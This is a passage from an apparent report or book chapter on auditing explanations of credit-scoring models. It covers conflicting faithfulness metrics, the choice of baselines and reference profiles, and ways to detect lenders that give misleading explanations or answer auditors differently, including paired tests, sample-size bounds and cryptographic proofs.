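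A single metric can also contradict itself if the auditor changes its settings. To calculate infidelity, she needs the scores for the remaining combinations. Suppose debts and missed payments together give 0.9, while credit history alone gives 0, as does an application with all three inputs replaced. One attribution simply lists how far the score drops when she removes each input by itself, and another gives the Shapley values:

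| Attribution (debts, missed payments, credit history) | Infidelity, removing one input at a time | Infidelity, removing two at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Single-removal effects: 0, 0.3, 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Shapley values: 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The first attribution scores perfectly if the auditor removes one input at a time, but much worse than the second if she removes pairs. The Shapley values also give debts and missed payments equal shares, so they don't help her choose between the two letters.

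Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four inputs for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each favour a different one of three explanations. The model is ordinary in its behaviour; for example, adding an adverse factor never lowers its score.

### Disagreement in practice

Constructed examples prove that metrics can disagree, but not that they often do. Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with one another. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which summarises their work, the method that came first on one metric often came last on another. This makes it hard to use the metrics to choose between explanation methods, which Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 can give conflicting accounts of the same decision by the same model.

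*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger comparison, had more encouraging results. It applied 13 explanation methods to four models that read documents such as receipts, forms and letters. It ranked the methods on each metric, then measured how closely the rankings matched with a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Five faithfulness metrics, including sufficiency, correlated strongly with one another. A sixth, which checks whether the attributions for a random group of inputs add up to the effect of removing that group, correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65.

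The metrics infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the others. Monotonicity gives only a pass or a fail, and a little noise is enough to cause a fail, so most explanations failed. A version of infidelity that adds random noise to the inputs gave nearly every method almost the same score, so an auditor who had picked infidelity for its clear formula would have learned very little from it. The researchers judged both metrics unreliable for this use.

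The agreement among the other metrics is encouraging, but they all removed parts of the document in the same way and used the same substitutes, so an error in that procedure could affect all of them. The correlations also concern rankings of methods over whole datasets, whereas an auditor often has to judge one letter. Two metrics may both rank SHAP above LIME over a dataset and still give different results for a particular applicant. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared verdicts case by case for explanations that language models wrote in ordinary sentences. On a set of commonsense questions, two faithfulness tests disagreed in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

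Methods that scored well didn't always agree with each other either. The three best methods overall in the document study were occlusion, raw attention and integrated gradients. Occlusion covers part of the input and records the change in output. Raw attention measures how strongly the network weights each part of the input. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a blank input to the real one. On one set of scanned documents, raw attention indicated that a model relied mainly on the image of the page, with up to 80% of the most important features there, while integrated gradients indicated that the same model relied mainly on the text. A company that wanted to tell its customers what the model relies on would have to choose between these opposite answers.

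### What the field has and hasn't agreed on

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) wrote the most comprehensive review of such metrics, *Unifying VXAI*. They went through 1,459 papers, found 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen groups measure faithfulness, which the reviewers call fidelity, and three more partly measure it. The reviewers conclude that there is no universally accepted way to measure faithfulness.

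The most popular approach, with 119 references, tests explanations on data with a known right answer. Researchers may build artificial data in which they know what should matter, or ask people to mark the relevant parts of real examples. Human marks are a poor guide to faithfulness because they record what a person would have relied on, and the model may rely on something else. If experienced loan officers marked the factors that should explain a refusal, few would mark the postcode. If the model had relied on the postcode, a truthful explanation citing it would then score worse than a false one citing debts.

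The reviewers recommend using several complementary metrics, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that evaluators should report any disagreements between them. This guards against picking the most flattering result. But an average of sufficiency and comprehensiveness would be hard to interpret, because the two metrics measure different things. Dembinsky and colleagues found several proposals for composite scores but no consensus on how to calculate them.

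### Problems with removing inputs

Most faithfulness metrics remove inputs, which can produce cases unlike any the model has seen. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, met this problem when they designed the Wells Fargo procedure for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. They tested it on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. One of the ten inputs counts the accounts on which a customer fell behind in the past twelve months, and another counts those from the past six. If the procedure replaces only the twelve-month count with an approved customer's, the result can be someone with two overdue accounts in the past six months and none in the past twelve. The model's estimate for that case proves little because no such customer can exist.

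Nair and colleagues suggest replacing closely related inputs together. This can change the letter. For one refused applicant, the procedure attributed the difference from an approved profile as follows (some shares are negative, so the positive ones can add up to more than 100%):

| Inputs treated separately | Share | Related inputs grouped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts overdue, past 12 months | 31% | Overdue accounts and amounts | 76% |
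| Amount overdue | 29% | Length of credit history | 30% |
| Length of credit history | 27% | Utilisation | 0% |
| Accounts overdue, past 6 months | 17% | Balances | −6% |

Grouping the inputs makes a letter with two reasons more informative, because it would mention overdue payments and a short credit history instead of overdue payments twice. An exact calculation would also take only 32 runs of the model for five groups, compared with about a billion for the lender's thirty separate inputs.

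Grouping inputs loses detail. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for a group covering credit cards doesn't show whether the applicant's balance was too high or her limit too low. An auditor also generally can't get a group's share by adding up the shares of its members. In the example above, the separate contributions of the three overdue-payment inputs add up to 4.55, but the inputs contributed 4.48 as a group. The difference is small here, but it could matter if two reasons were nearly tied.

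The choice of substitute, or baseline, is another difficulty. An auditor could replace the applicant's debts with zero, the average among all applicants, or the value for someone who only just passed, and get a different faithfulness score each time. To choose in a principled way, Saifullah and colleagues replaced between 10% and 80% of each document with each candidate substitute, measured how far the model's performance fell, and kept the substitute that lowered it least. They reasoned that every substitute removes information, so any extra fall in performance probably comes from the strangeness of the altered document. This method doesn't fully solve the problem, because a substitute might also lower performance less by removing less information.

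### Circular tests and missing pass marks

Some metrics closely resemble the explanation methods they are supposed to judge. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method in the document study, but several of the metrics also cover parts of the input, using the same substitutes as occlusion, and record the change in output. Occlusion may deserve its rank, since it directly measures something about the model, but its similarity to the metrics also gave it an advantage unrelated to its accuracy.

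Dembinsky and colleagues raise a related concern about methods that optimise a metric while producing the explanation. Many counterfactual methods, for example, search for the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision. Testing whether the change is small then mostly confirms that the search worked. An auditor should therefore ask how the provider generated its explanations before choosing a metric.

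Dembinsky and colleagues found few clear thresholds for these metrics in the literature, and a comprehensiveness of 0.3 might be excellent for one model and poor for another. They suggest comparing the explanation with a random one. The lender's auditor could also calculate comprehensiveness for every set of factors the letter could have named. If there are ten factors and the letter names two, there are 45 possible pairs. A rank of third out of 45 is much easier to understand than a comprehensiveness of 0.3, although the auditor still has to decide whether third is good enough.

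Lending has a natural threshold that many other uses lack, because the model either refuses an application or doesn't. The stricter of the two criteria for the lender's letter requires that replacing the named inputs bring the estimate down to the cutoff. This is comprehensiveness with a pass mark added. Taking the pass mark from the decision itself is usually better than borrowing a number from a research paper about photographs.

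### Evaluation toolkits

Auditors rarely have to program these metrics themselves. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) describes Quantus, a software package with more than 30 of them, as one of the most comprehensive toolkits. A comparative survey found that Quantus covered only six of twelve properties that researchers commonly want explanations to have, though no other toolkit surveyed covered as many.

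Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, describe gaps in other evaluation toolkits. OpenXAI relies on synthetic data, M4 tests faithfulness but not whether explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly, and Ferret works only with text. They also warn that evaluators can change the result, intentionally or not, by adjusting a metric's settings. Two auditors could both report "sufficiency, calculated with a standard toolkit" and get different scores because one used zeros as the baseline and the other used averages. An audit report should therefore give the baseline, the number of inputs removed at once, any grouping, and the software version, so that others can repeat the calculation.

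### Can the context settle the choice?

These problems have made some researchers pessimistic. Shanklin and colleagues cite a study of such metrics that found some of them "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Another study questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal at all for networks that process graphs. Shanklin and colleagues consider faithfulness a reasonable but incomplete requirement, because it requires an explanation's claim about the model to be true without specifying what the claim is.

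Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in a common form. Each metric specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons into one score. All eight score an explanation by the model's outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. But each measures a different quantity exactly, so their disagreement isn't measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask which metric fits the purpose of the explanation.

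Shanklin and colleagues' argument seems right about sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which test clearly different claims. It is less convincing about baselines, where the difference is sometimes just bad measurement. For example, a baseline that produces an impossible applicant, with two recent overdue accounts but none in the past year, doesn't reflect a different view of what a reason means. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, including the reference used for removing inputs, could be seen either as different views of what a reason means or as bad measurement.

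Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on the Wells Fargo procedure, which divides the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, among the factors using Shapley values measured against an approved reference profile. The bank's letter then names the factors with the largest shares. They prove that this selection is equivalent to maximising a particular faithfulness metric. To compute the metric, an auditor replaces groups of factors with their reference values and checks whether the log-odds fall further when a group contains more of the factors named in the letter. Groups with very few or nearly all of the factors count most. If an auditor chose this metric, the bank's letters would always get the best possible score for their length by construction, so the result would tell her nothing new.

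#### The reference profile

The context helps in choosing a reference. Shanklin and colleagues argue for an approved profile close to the cutoff. A refusal letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving her, and one of the two methods in the official US guidance compares her with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. A reference near the cutoff also better shows applicants where they fell short.

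The bank's procedure allows this choice, but Nair and colleagues used a much stronger profile in their illustration. The cutoff was a 25% probability of default, and the reference profile's probability was only 1.6%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%, which in log-odds is 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the cutoff. About 93% of the difference that the procedure divided up was therefore below the cutoff, where she would have been approved.

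The procedure attributed 59% of the difference to the applicant's short credit history and 31% to her three recent credit inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit. A letter that gave one reason would mention her credit history, which she can do little about except wait. Yet the recent inquiries accounted for 1.01 of the difference, more than four times the amount by which she fell short of approval. Since the researchers found little interaction between these factors, she would probably have been approved with the same credit history and no recent inquiries.

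The argument narrows the choice of reference but doesn't settle it. The other official method uses the average among all applicants, so the guidance doesn't require a reference near the cutoff, and many different profiles lie near the cutoff. Nair and colleagues discuss using the profile closest to the applicant, which would show her the smallest change sufficient for approval. But the lender estimates the cutoff from data, so the exact distance is uncertain, and a different reference for each applicant would be harder to explain. The closest profile might also have a longer credit history, which she can't get quickly. Nair and colleagues suggest limiting the comparison to factors that applicants can change more easily.

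#### Joint effects

Knowing that an explanation is for a credit notice doesn't settle how it should treat factors that matter only in combination. Dividing a joint effect between the factors, as Shapley values do, avoids counting it twice, but the letter may then leave out the correction that would help the applicant most. The American credit-notice duty doesn't specify whether avoiding double counting or helping the applicant should take priority.

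Shanklin and colleagues do not resolve the conflict. They also leave it to later work to decide which model response to reward and how to combine the comparisons.

An auditor can't postpone these questions, but she can often avoid them by asking the lender for a more precise letter. "High debt" has several meanings, and each needs a different test. If the letter instead says "We would have approved this application if you had made no other credit applications this year," she can test that single claim by changing the inputs accordingly and running the model once. Lenders could remove much of the uncertainty of faithfulness metrics by rewriting their letters this way.

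### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for a more radical solution, which is to use interpretable models for such decisions instead of models that need post-hoc explanations. If a simpler explanation matched the original model in every case, organisations could use the explanation instead of the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and those people have no way of knowing that their explanation is wrong.

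Even close agreement doesn't show that the explanation and the model use the same inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and said COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS might use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. The journalists' model could then predict the scores fairly well but be wrong about how COMPAS produced them.

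The first part of this argument applies to a simplified copy of the whole model, but it is too strong for refusal letters, because a statement about one decision can be exactly true without reproducing the model. Rudin has other objections to counterfactual statements, including that the smallest sufficient change may differ from person to person. These are good reasons to choose counterfactuals carefully, but they don't make them false.

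The stronger argument for interpretable models is that they need not be less accurate. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth for tables of meaningful data, which is what most lenders have. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. One rule depends on sex, which may be objectionable, but anyone can see that and argue about it. A short model also leaves less room for clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of 130-factor forms will contain at least one mistake.

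The bank's experiment gives her some support. Nair and colleagues trained one neural network without constraints and another in which six of the inputs could push the predicted risk in only one direction, so that more overdue accounts, for example, could never lower it. On new data, the constrained network was slightly better at ranking defaulters above other customers, scoring 0.797 against 0.787, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. But the data were simulated, and the constrained network is still far too complicated to read.

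An interpretable model lets an auditor see exactly what the model does, but she still has to decide which reasons the letter to the applicant should mention. In an old-fashioned scorecard, each factor's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and a reference value, so she can check the reasons in the letter with simple arithmetic. She still needs to choose the reference, however, and a different one can change the order of the reasons. Models made of rules also bring back the problem of joint effects. If the rule is "refuse when debts exceed 45% of income and credit history is under three years", the reason for a refusal is easy to see, but it isn't clear which of the two conditions is the principal reason.

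Even a scorecard's weights are easy to misread. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that when inputs are correlated, their weights no longer adequately show how much each contributes. If a scorecard includes both card balances and utilisation, which tend to rise together, the weight may fall mostly on one of them almost by accident. The score is still calculated exactly, but the letter would mention whichever input got the weight, even though "high utilisation" and "high balances" may describe the same problem.

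Simple models also tend to be less accurate on complex tasks, as Mumuni and Mumuni point out. A large language model can process a free-text business plan better than any scorecard can, so a lender that relies on such documents has good reason to use a more complex model. Rudin concedes that good interpretable models take skill and effort to build, and that finding the best small set of rules can be computationally very hard. Many organisations have no one who can build such models.

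Rudin sees the commercial incentive as the hardest obstacle, because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its business if its model were simple enough for customers to write on an index card. She considers banning opaque models from some high-stakes uses wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. Her milder proposal would make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. An auditor could ask for that comparison today, and Dembinsky and colleagues also mention it as a way to decide whether an opaque model is justified. A lender with its own model and repayment records could probably produce a first version within a few weeks. A lender that buys its scores might have to ask the provider, which has little reason to show that its customers could manage without it.

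## Checking the explanations of a provider that may not be honest

Faithfulness metrics are hard to interpret even when everyone is honest. An auditor who relies on them also has to assume that the provider produces its explanations the way it claims to and gives the auditor the same answers it gives everyone else. A lender that refuses people for unlawful reasons has a strong motive to violate both assumptions, because an applicant could use a true explanation against it in court.

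A refused loan applicant and her lender have opposing interests, which makes this what Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call an adversarial context in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. By contrast, a developer debugging her own model wants the most revealing explanation she can get, as does a company building a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it. An adviser who keeps giving her clients false explanations eventually loses their trust, but a lender runs much less risk of this because it sends each applicant one letter and may never deal with her again.

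### Choosing a convenient explanation

A lender can mislead applicants without stating anything false. Bordt and colleagues argue that because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, many explanations fit the same refusal, and the lender can pick the one that suits it.

One study applied four explanation methods to one person's result from a model that predicted income from 12 inputs. SHAP attributed a large share of the result to the first input, while a counterfactual-based method ranked the ninth input highest. On German Credit, a public dataset of bank customers that researchers often use, the study found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that larger savings would have led to approval, without mentioning that being ten years older would have done so too.

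The provider can also influence an explanation through decisions that seem purely technical, such as the choice of comparison group or model. In a small example by Bordt and colleagues, changing the comparison group moved almost the whole attribution from one input to another. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP's explanation of the same prediction could differ quite a lot depending on which model made it. An auditor can hardly object to a lender's choice between two equally accurate models.

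Bordt and colleagues conclude from this that local post-hoc explanations are "either trivial or harmful" in adversarial contexts. That is too strong for refusal letters, because an auditor can still check whether a precise counterfactual statement is true, whatever the lender's motive for choosing it. She can also require the lender to commit in writing to one method, with the same settings and comparison group for every applicant, so that it can't pick the most convenient reason in each case.

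The lender could still pick an explanation method that rarely mentions embarrassing inputs. The auditor could check for this by explaining a sample of refusals again with two or three other reasonable methods. If the postcode is a leading reason for a third of the refusals under each of those methods but for none under the lender's, the lender should explain the difference. Several research groups have shown that providers can also manipulate explanation tools to hide a model's use of a protected feature.

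### Why one letter can't expose a lie

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a dishonest provider to a club bouncer who turns a man away because of the colour of his skin, but tells him the reason is his white shoes. The man can check that he is wearing white shoes and that the bouncer has refused him, and both facts fit the explanation. An honest bouncer enforcing a rule against white shoes would have done and said the same.

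Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a dishonest provider can always explain a refusal without revealing its real basis. They divide a model's inputs into permitted features and those the provider wants to hide, such as age or nationality. For any refused loan applicant, exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that use only permitted features would also refuse her, because each rule that refuses her has an opposite that accepts her. A dishonest lender can base its explanation on one of these rules. An honest lender could give the same refusal and the same reason, so the applicant can't tell from the letter whether the lender is honest.

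The proof applies to a provider whose reasons are true of the applicant. A man turned away from a club for wearing white shoes cannot tell that this is a false reason until he sees someone else admitted in white shoes. TikTok did not meet this condition when it cited comments from an account that had never made any, so the account's own history was enough to show that the explanation was false.

### Testing pairs of applicants

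An auditor can use the same idea systematically by looking for two applicants who are alike in every permitted feature but get different decisions, which Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair. A model that used only permitted features would treat them alike, so one pair proves that the model uses something else. Conversely, if the hidden features ever change a decision, at least one such pair exists. An auditor who tried every possible application would be certain to find it, but even a modest number of input features produces too many combinations to try.

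Real applicants who match in every permitted feature are rare, so an auditor who can query the model creates a matching pair by resubmitting an application with only the protected features changed. The housing audits that algorithm audits are named after used the same logic with human testers.

Le Merrer and Trédan tested how often such pairs occur. They trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 clients by 24 features. They treated four features as protected: employment, age, sex and marital status combined, and being a foreigner. They then took 50 clients the networks had not seen and gave each one the protected features of each of the other 49, producing 2,450 altered profiles. The table shows how often the model's decision changed, and how many random pairs an auditor would need for a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair.

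| Features changed | Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% (1 in 24) | 107 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% (1 in 44) | 201 |
| Employment | 1.86% (1 in 54) | 246 |
| Age | 1.40% (1 in 71) | 327 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% (1 in 370) | 1,704 |

The last column uses the standard formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for the chance that n random pairs include at least one incoherent pair, where p is the fraction of all pairs that are incoherent. Le Merrer and Trédan give larger numbers, from 160 pairs for all four features to 2,555 for sex and marital status. They say 99% confidence requires this many pairs, but the formula gives exactly these two numbers for 99.9%.

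Either way, an auditor to whom the lender has given access can easily send a few hundred queries. This is much harder without the lender's cooperation, because a provider can limit how many queries anyone sends, or block whoever sends too many. Le Merrer and Trédan also tried giving clients random values, such as any age from 18 to 100, and the decision changed in 8.09% of cases. Random values make the search quicker, but a provider could more easily recognise the odd profiles they produce as a test.

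An auditor who finds a pair has strong evidence, provided she has ruled out other differences. The lender must not have retrained its model between the two queries, and her list of permitted features must be complete. If she uses the live system instead of a test copy, the first application may count as a recent credit inquiry and lower the second applicant's score.

An auditor who finds no pair learns much less. After 107 clean pairs she can be 99% confident that the rate is below 4.25%, but if the true rate were 0.27%, she would still find no pair about three times in four. The rates also varied a lot between the 30 networks, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points when all four features changed, so she can't assume another lender's model would be as easy to catch.

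The test also misses some kinds of discrimination. If the lender counts the postcode as a permitted feature and uses it as a stand-in for ethnicity, the auditor keeps the postcode fixed in every pair and doesn't detect the discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more for her debts and rewards the other more for his income. Because the decisions match, the applicants don't form an incoherent pair. Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc explanations can't certify that a model's reasoning is fair either, because many models are compatible with the same explanations.

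A pair found somewhere in the data also doesn't show why the lender refused a particular applicant. The auditor has to change the age in her application to find out whether it decided her case.

### How many letters would outsiders need?

Even if the lender doesn't let anyone choose queries, a consumer group could collect the letters that thousands of applicants received and check whether the explanations fit the decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many cases this takes.

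They treat a local explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to imitate the model inside that region. With the Anchors method, the region might be everyone whose debts exceed 45% of income and whose credit history is under three years, and the rule is "refuse". LIME and gradient-based methods implicitly use a small neighbourhood around the applicant, with a linear rule inside it.

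The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the simple rule gives the wrong answer. Write f for the model, g for the simple rule and R for the region:

local loss = probability that g(x′) ≠ f(x′), for a random applicant x′ in R

If the model approves 5% of the people in the region above, the explanation "refuse" has a local loss of 5%. The auditor sets a threshold γ for an acceptable local loss, say 10%, and wants to estimate the fraction of all applicants whose explanations have a local loss above γ. This fraction is the provider's overall score.

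Accuracy alone is easy to achieve, because the provider can shrink the region until it contains only the applicant. The explanation "The model refuses people exactly like you" is always correct but tells the applicant nothing useful. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore also measure the share of all applicants that falls in each region. The smallest share is the explanations' locality, λ. If λ is 0.02, every region contains at least 2% of applicants.

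Locality determines how much evidence the auditor gets. In a random sample of 1,000 applicants, about 20 will fall in a region that covers 2% of all applicants. If the model refused all 20, she can be 95% confident that the local loss is below about 14%. A region that covers one applicant in 100,000 would usually contain nobody else in the sample, and she would need about two million letters to get 20 cases.

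The main theorem turns this into a lower bound. Let ε be the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, one for the threshold γ and one for the estimated fraction. For any auditing procedure, there is a model and a set of explanations with locality λ such that the procedure gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if the number of cases n satisfies

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the required number of cases grows roughly as 1/λ. One might hope to get around this by combining weak evidence from many regions that contain only one or two cases each. The proof closes off that route by constructing models for which fewer than about 1/ε cases from a region carry no information at all about which model produced them.

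Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a procedure that works if the regions are large enough. The auditor splits her cases into two halves and uses the second to test the explanations given in the first. Leaving out logarithmic factors, with ε₁ as the tolerance for the threshold and ε₂ for the fraction, she needs at most about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases. This also grows as 1/λ, so the two bounds match closely in their dependence on locality.

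#### The sphere example

Whether outsiders can audit explanations therefore depends on how small λ is in practice. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple case in which λ has to be tiny. The data lie on three concentric spheres in d-dimensional space, where d is the number of input features. The model puts points on the inner and outer spheres in one class and points on the middle sphere in the other. An explanation may use any ball-shaped region and any linear rule, so it has to separate the classes with a flat boundary.

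For a point on the outer sphere, a large region contains too much curvature for a flat boundary to fit, so the local loss is at least one sixth. With d inputs, a lower loss requires a region that covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. For two inputs that is a third, which is not a problem. For 20 inputs it is about one case in 1.2 billion, and for the lender's 30 it would be one in 69 trillion. No one could collect anywhere near that many loan applications.

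Real loan applications do not lie on spheres, and the lender's model may be much closer to linear. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect regions to be extremely small for images, but accept that Anchors can give useful and auditable explanations for tables with few columns. Whether outsiders can check the lender's explanations therefore depends largely on the method. A few thousand letters could be enough to check a rule that covers 2% of applicants, but outsiders might not be able to check a LIME explanation with a very small neighbourhood.

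#### What the bounds leave open

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to the model "are never in a position to *guarantee* trust" in it. A later learning theory paper, *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), applies directly to Anchors-type explanations and supports the finding that very small regions make auditing hard. But the lower bound concerns the worst case. For any given auditor, there is some model and set of explanations that it would fail to audit correctly, but a particular lender's may be much easier to audit.

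The bound also assumes that the auditor receives random cases. If she can choose them, she can write 1,000 applications with high debts and short credit histories and test the rule on those, however rare such applicants are. The applications still have to be realistic, because the local loss covers only people who might apply. The analysis doesn't cover SHAP, because its shares come with neither a region nor a simple rule.

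However, a low loss is only a minimum requirement. An explanation can imitate the model closely and still mislead, for example by describing a region in terms of debts when the people in it also share a postcode. Passing this test rules out little more than explanations that are unrelated to the model.

### What more access can solve

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see an outside auditor with more access to the model as the only way forward. The bounds suggest that choosing the queries would already help a great deal, even without seeing the weights. With the weights, an auditor can also replace sampling with mathematical proof. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) develops a method for finding inputs that, if held constant, guarantee the model's answer however the other inputs change within a stated range. An auditor could then confirm, without relying on a sample of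 altered applications, that the applicant's debts and missed payments were enough for a refusal. Such proofs are hard to complete for neural networks, so the paper also defines a weaker version that allows for inputs whose effect the software can't determine.

Bordt and colleagues are more doubtful that access can make explanations useful for auditing. An auditor with the source code can check that the provider ran its explanation method properly and with sensible settings, but not that it chose the correct explanation, because there may not be one. They add that an auditor who can query the model no longer needs the provider's explanations. To find out whether the lender discriminates, she should test its decisions directly.

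Ignoring the lender's explanations makes sense in an audit of discrimination, but an auditor hired to find out whether the refusal letters are true has to examine them. She can still ignore the lender's own evidence that the letters are true, such as a chart of average faithfulness scores. She should choose the alterations, run the model and work out the result herself.

### Keeping some knowledge from the provider

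All these tests fail if the provider recognises the auditor's queries and answers them differently. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) describes two episodes involving Meta. Scientists found inconsistencies in data that the company had given them through a sharing programme, and critics of a joint study of Facebook's recommendations pointed out that the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. These episodes don't prove that Meta intended to deceive anyone, but they show that an auditor may not be studying the system that ordinary users get.

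One possible remedy is for the auditor to collect cases whose correct answers she already knows and send them to the model. A good model whose answers haven't been altered will get some wrong, but not too many. If the provider has altered answers to appear fair, the changes will usually make some of them less accurate, so the auditor can detect the manipulation from an unusually high error rate.

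Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that comparing a provider's answers with those an auditor expects is useless if the provider knows what she expects, since it can then always find answers that seem both fair and honest. A public benchmark therefore doesn't work for this check. How much a private dataset helps depends on the data. If its correct answers happen to favour neither of the groups being compared, fair-looking answers raise no suspicion and the auditor has no chance of detecting manipulation.

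The experiments used American census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, with audits of up to 5,000 queries. Unfairness was measured as the difference between two groups' rates of positive results. A dishonest provider could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. More queries eliminated the problem for the easiest task, recognising whether someone is smiling, because good models make few errors on it and the auditor can set a strict limit. In the other three cases, some unfairness remained hidden even with large audits. Predicting loan repayment is also hard, so a lender could probably hide some unfairness from a large audit too.

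The auditor can also get private knowledge from answers that the provider gave before it had any reason to alter them. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe such answers as ideal but unrealistic to obtain. They may be easier to get in lending, because every refused applicant has received one by letter. With the help of a consumer group, the auditor could collect fifty letters directly from applicants, without telling the lender whose they are. She could then ask the lender to reproduce a larger batch of decisions that includes those fifty, and compare the results with the letters. This would expose a lender that uses one model for applicants and another for auditors, unless it looked up its old answers. To make that harder, she could add slightly altered copies of the fifty applications, though she would have no letters to compare those answers with.

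### Using explanations to save queries

An honest provider's explanations can greatly reduce the work of an audit. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether changing a single feature, such as sex, ever changes a model's decision. This is the paired test again, with random pairs as the baseline.

For a linear model, such as a simple scorecard, one query can be enough to show whether the model uses an applicant's sex. The auditor submits an application and asks for the nearest one that would get the opposite decision. The shortest path to a flat decision boundary is perpendicular to it, so each input changes in proportion to its weight. The value for sex therefore changes if and only if the model uses it. This test works only if the provider returns the mathematically nearest application. A lender that sensibly suggests only changes an applicant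 can make would leave sex unchanged for everyone, and the test would never detect that the model uses it.

A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of questions, and its natural explanation is the list of questions that led to the decision. If sex isn't on the list, the auditor alters one answer so that the next application takes a different branch, and continues until she finds it or has explored the tree. Yadav and colleagues tried this on data about credit card defaults, with sex as the feature of interest:

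| Depth of tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17 | 176 |
| 12 | 36 | 276 |
| 15 | 54 | 905 |

Anchors were less dependable. In the worst case they gave the auditor no more information than the decision, although typical anchors more than halved the number of queries she needed on an income dataset.

These savings depend on a truthful provider. Yadav and colleagues note that if the provider answers with a different model than the one in use, the auditor can't detect this by querying. They suggest that the provider could hand its model to a trusted third party who answers the queries. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can check them, but this may take more queries than the explanations save. To estimate an anchor's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, the auditor needs about 26,500 queries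 by their formula. To detect a feature that changes the decision in 1% of pairs, she needs only about 460 random pairs and no explanations. An auditor who suspects the provider of lying is therefore better off without its explanations, which agrees with Bordt and colleagues' advice.

An auditor can easily check only part of a counterfactual explanation. She can confirm with one query that the suggested change would reverse the decision. Finding out whether a smaller change would also have reversed it is much harder, because she has to search all the possible smaller changes.

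### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography can rule out some lies without showing anyone the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves to a loan applicant that her explanation came from the lender's model and from the method the lender said it would use.

The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the lender can't later find different weights that match it. The lender can commit to the explanation method's settings in the same way. It has then committed to one model and one set of settings for all applicants.

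For each application, the lender then sends a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model and settings. A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that convinces the recipient that a statement is true without revealing why. A proof of a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing the applicant's check.

ExpProof uses LIME, which alters the applicant's record at random. The lender and the applicant each contribute a secret number, and the sum of the two determines the alterations. Otherwise, a dishonest lender could try many sets of random alterations and keep the explanation it liked best. The proof shows only that the published answer is close enough to the best possible one, which takes less work than repeating LIME's final calculation to find it.

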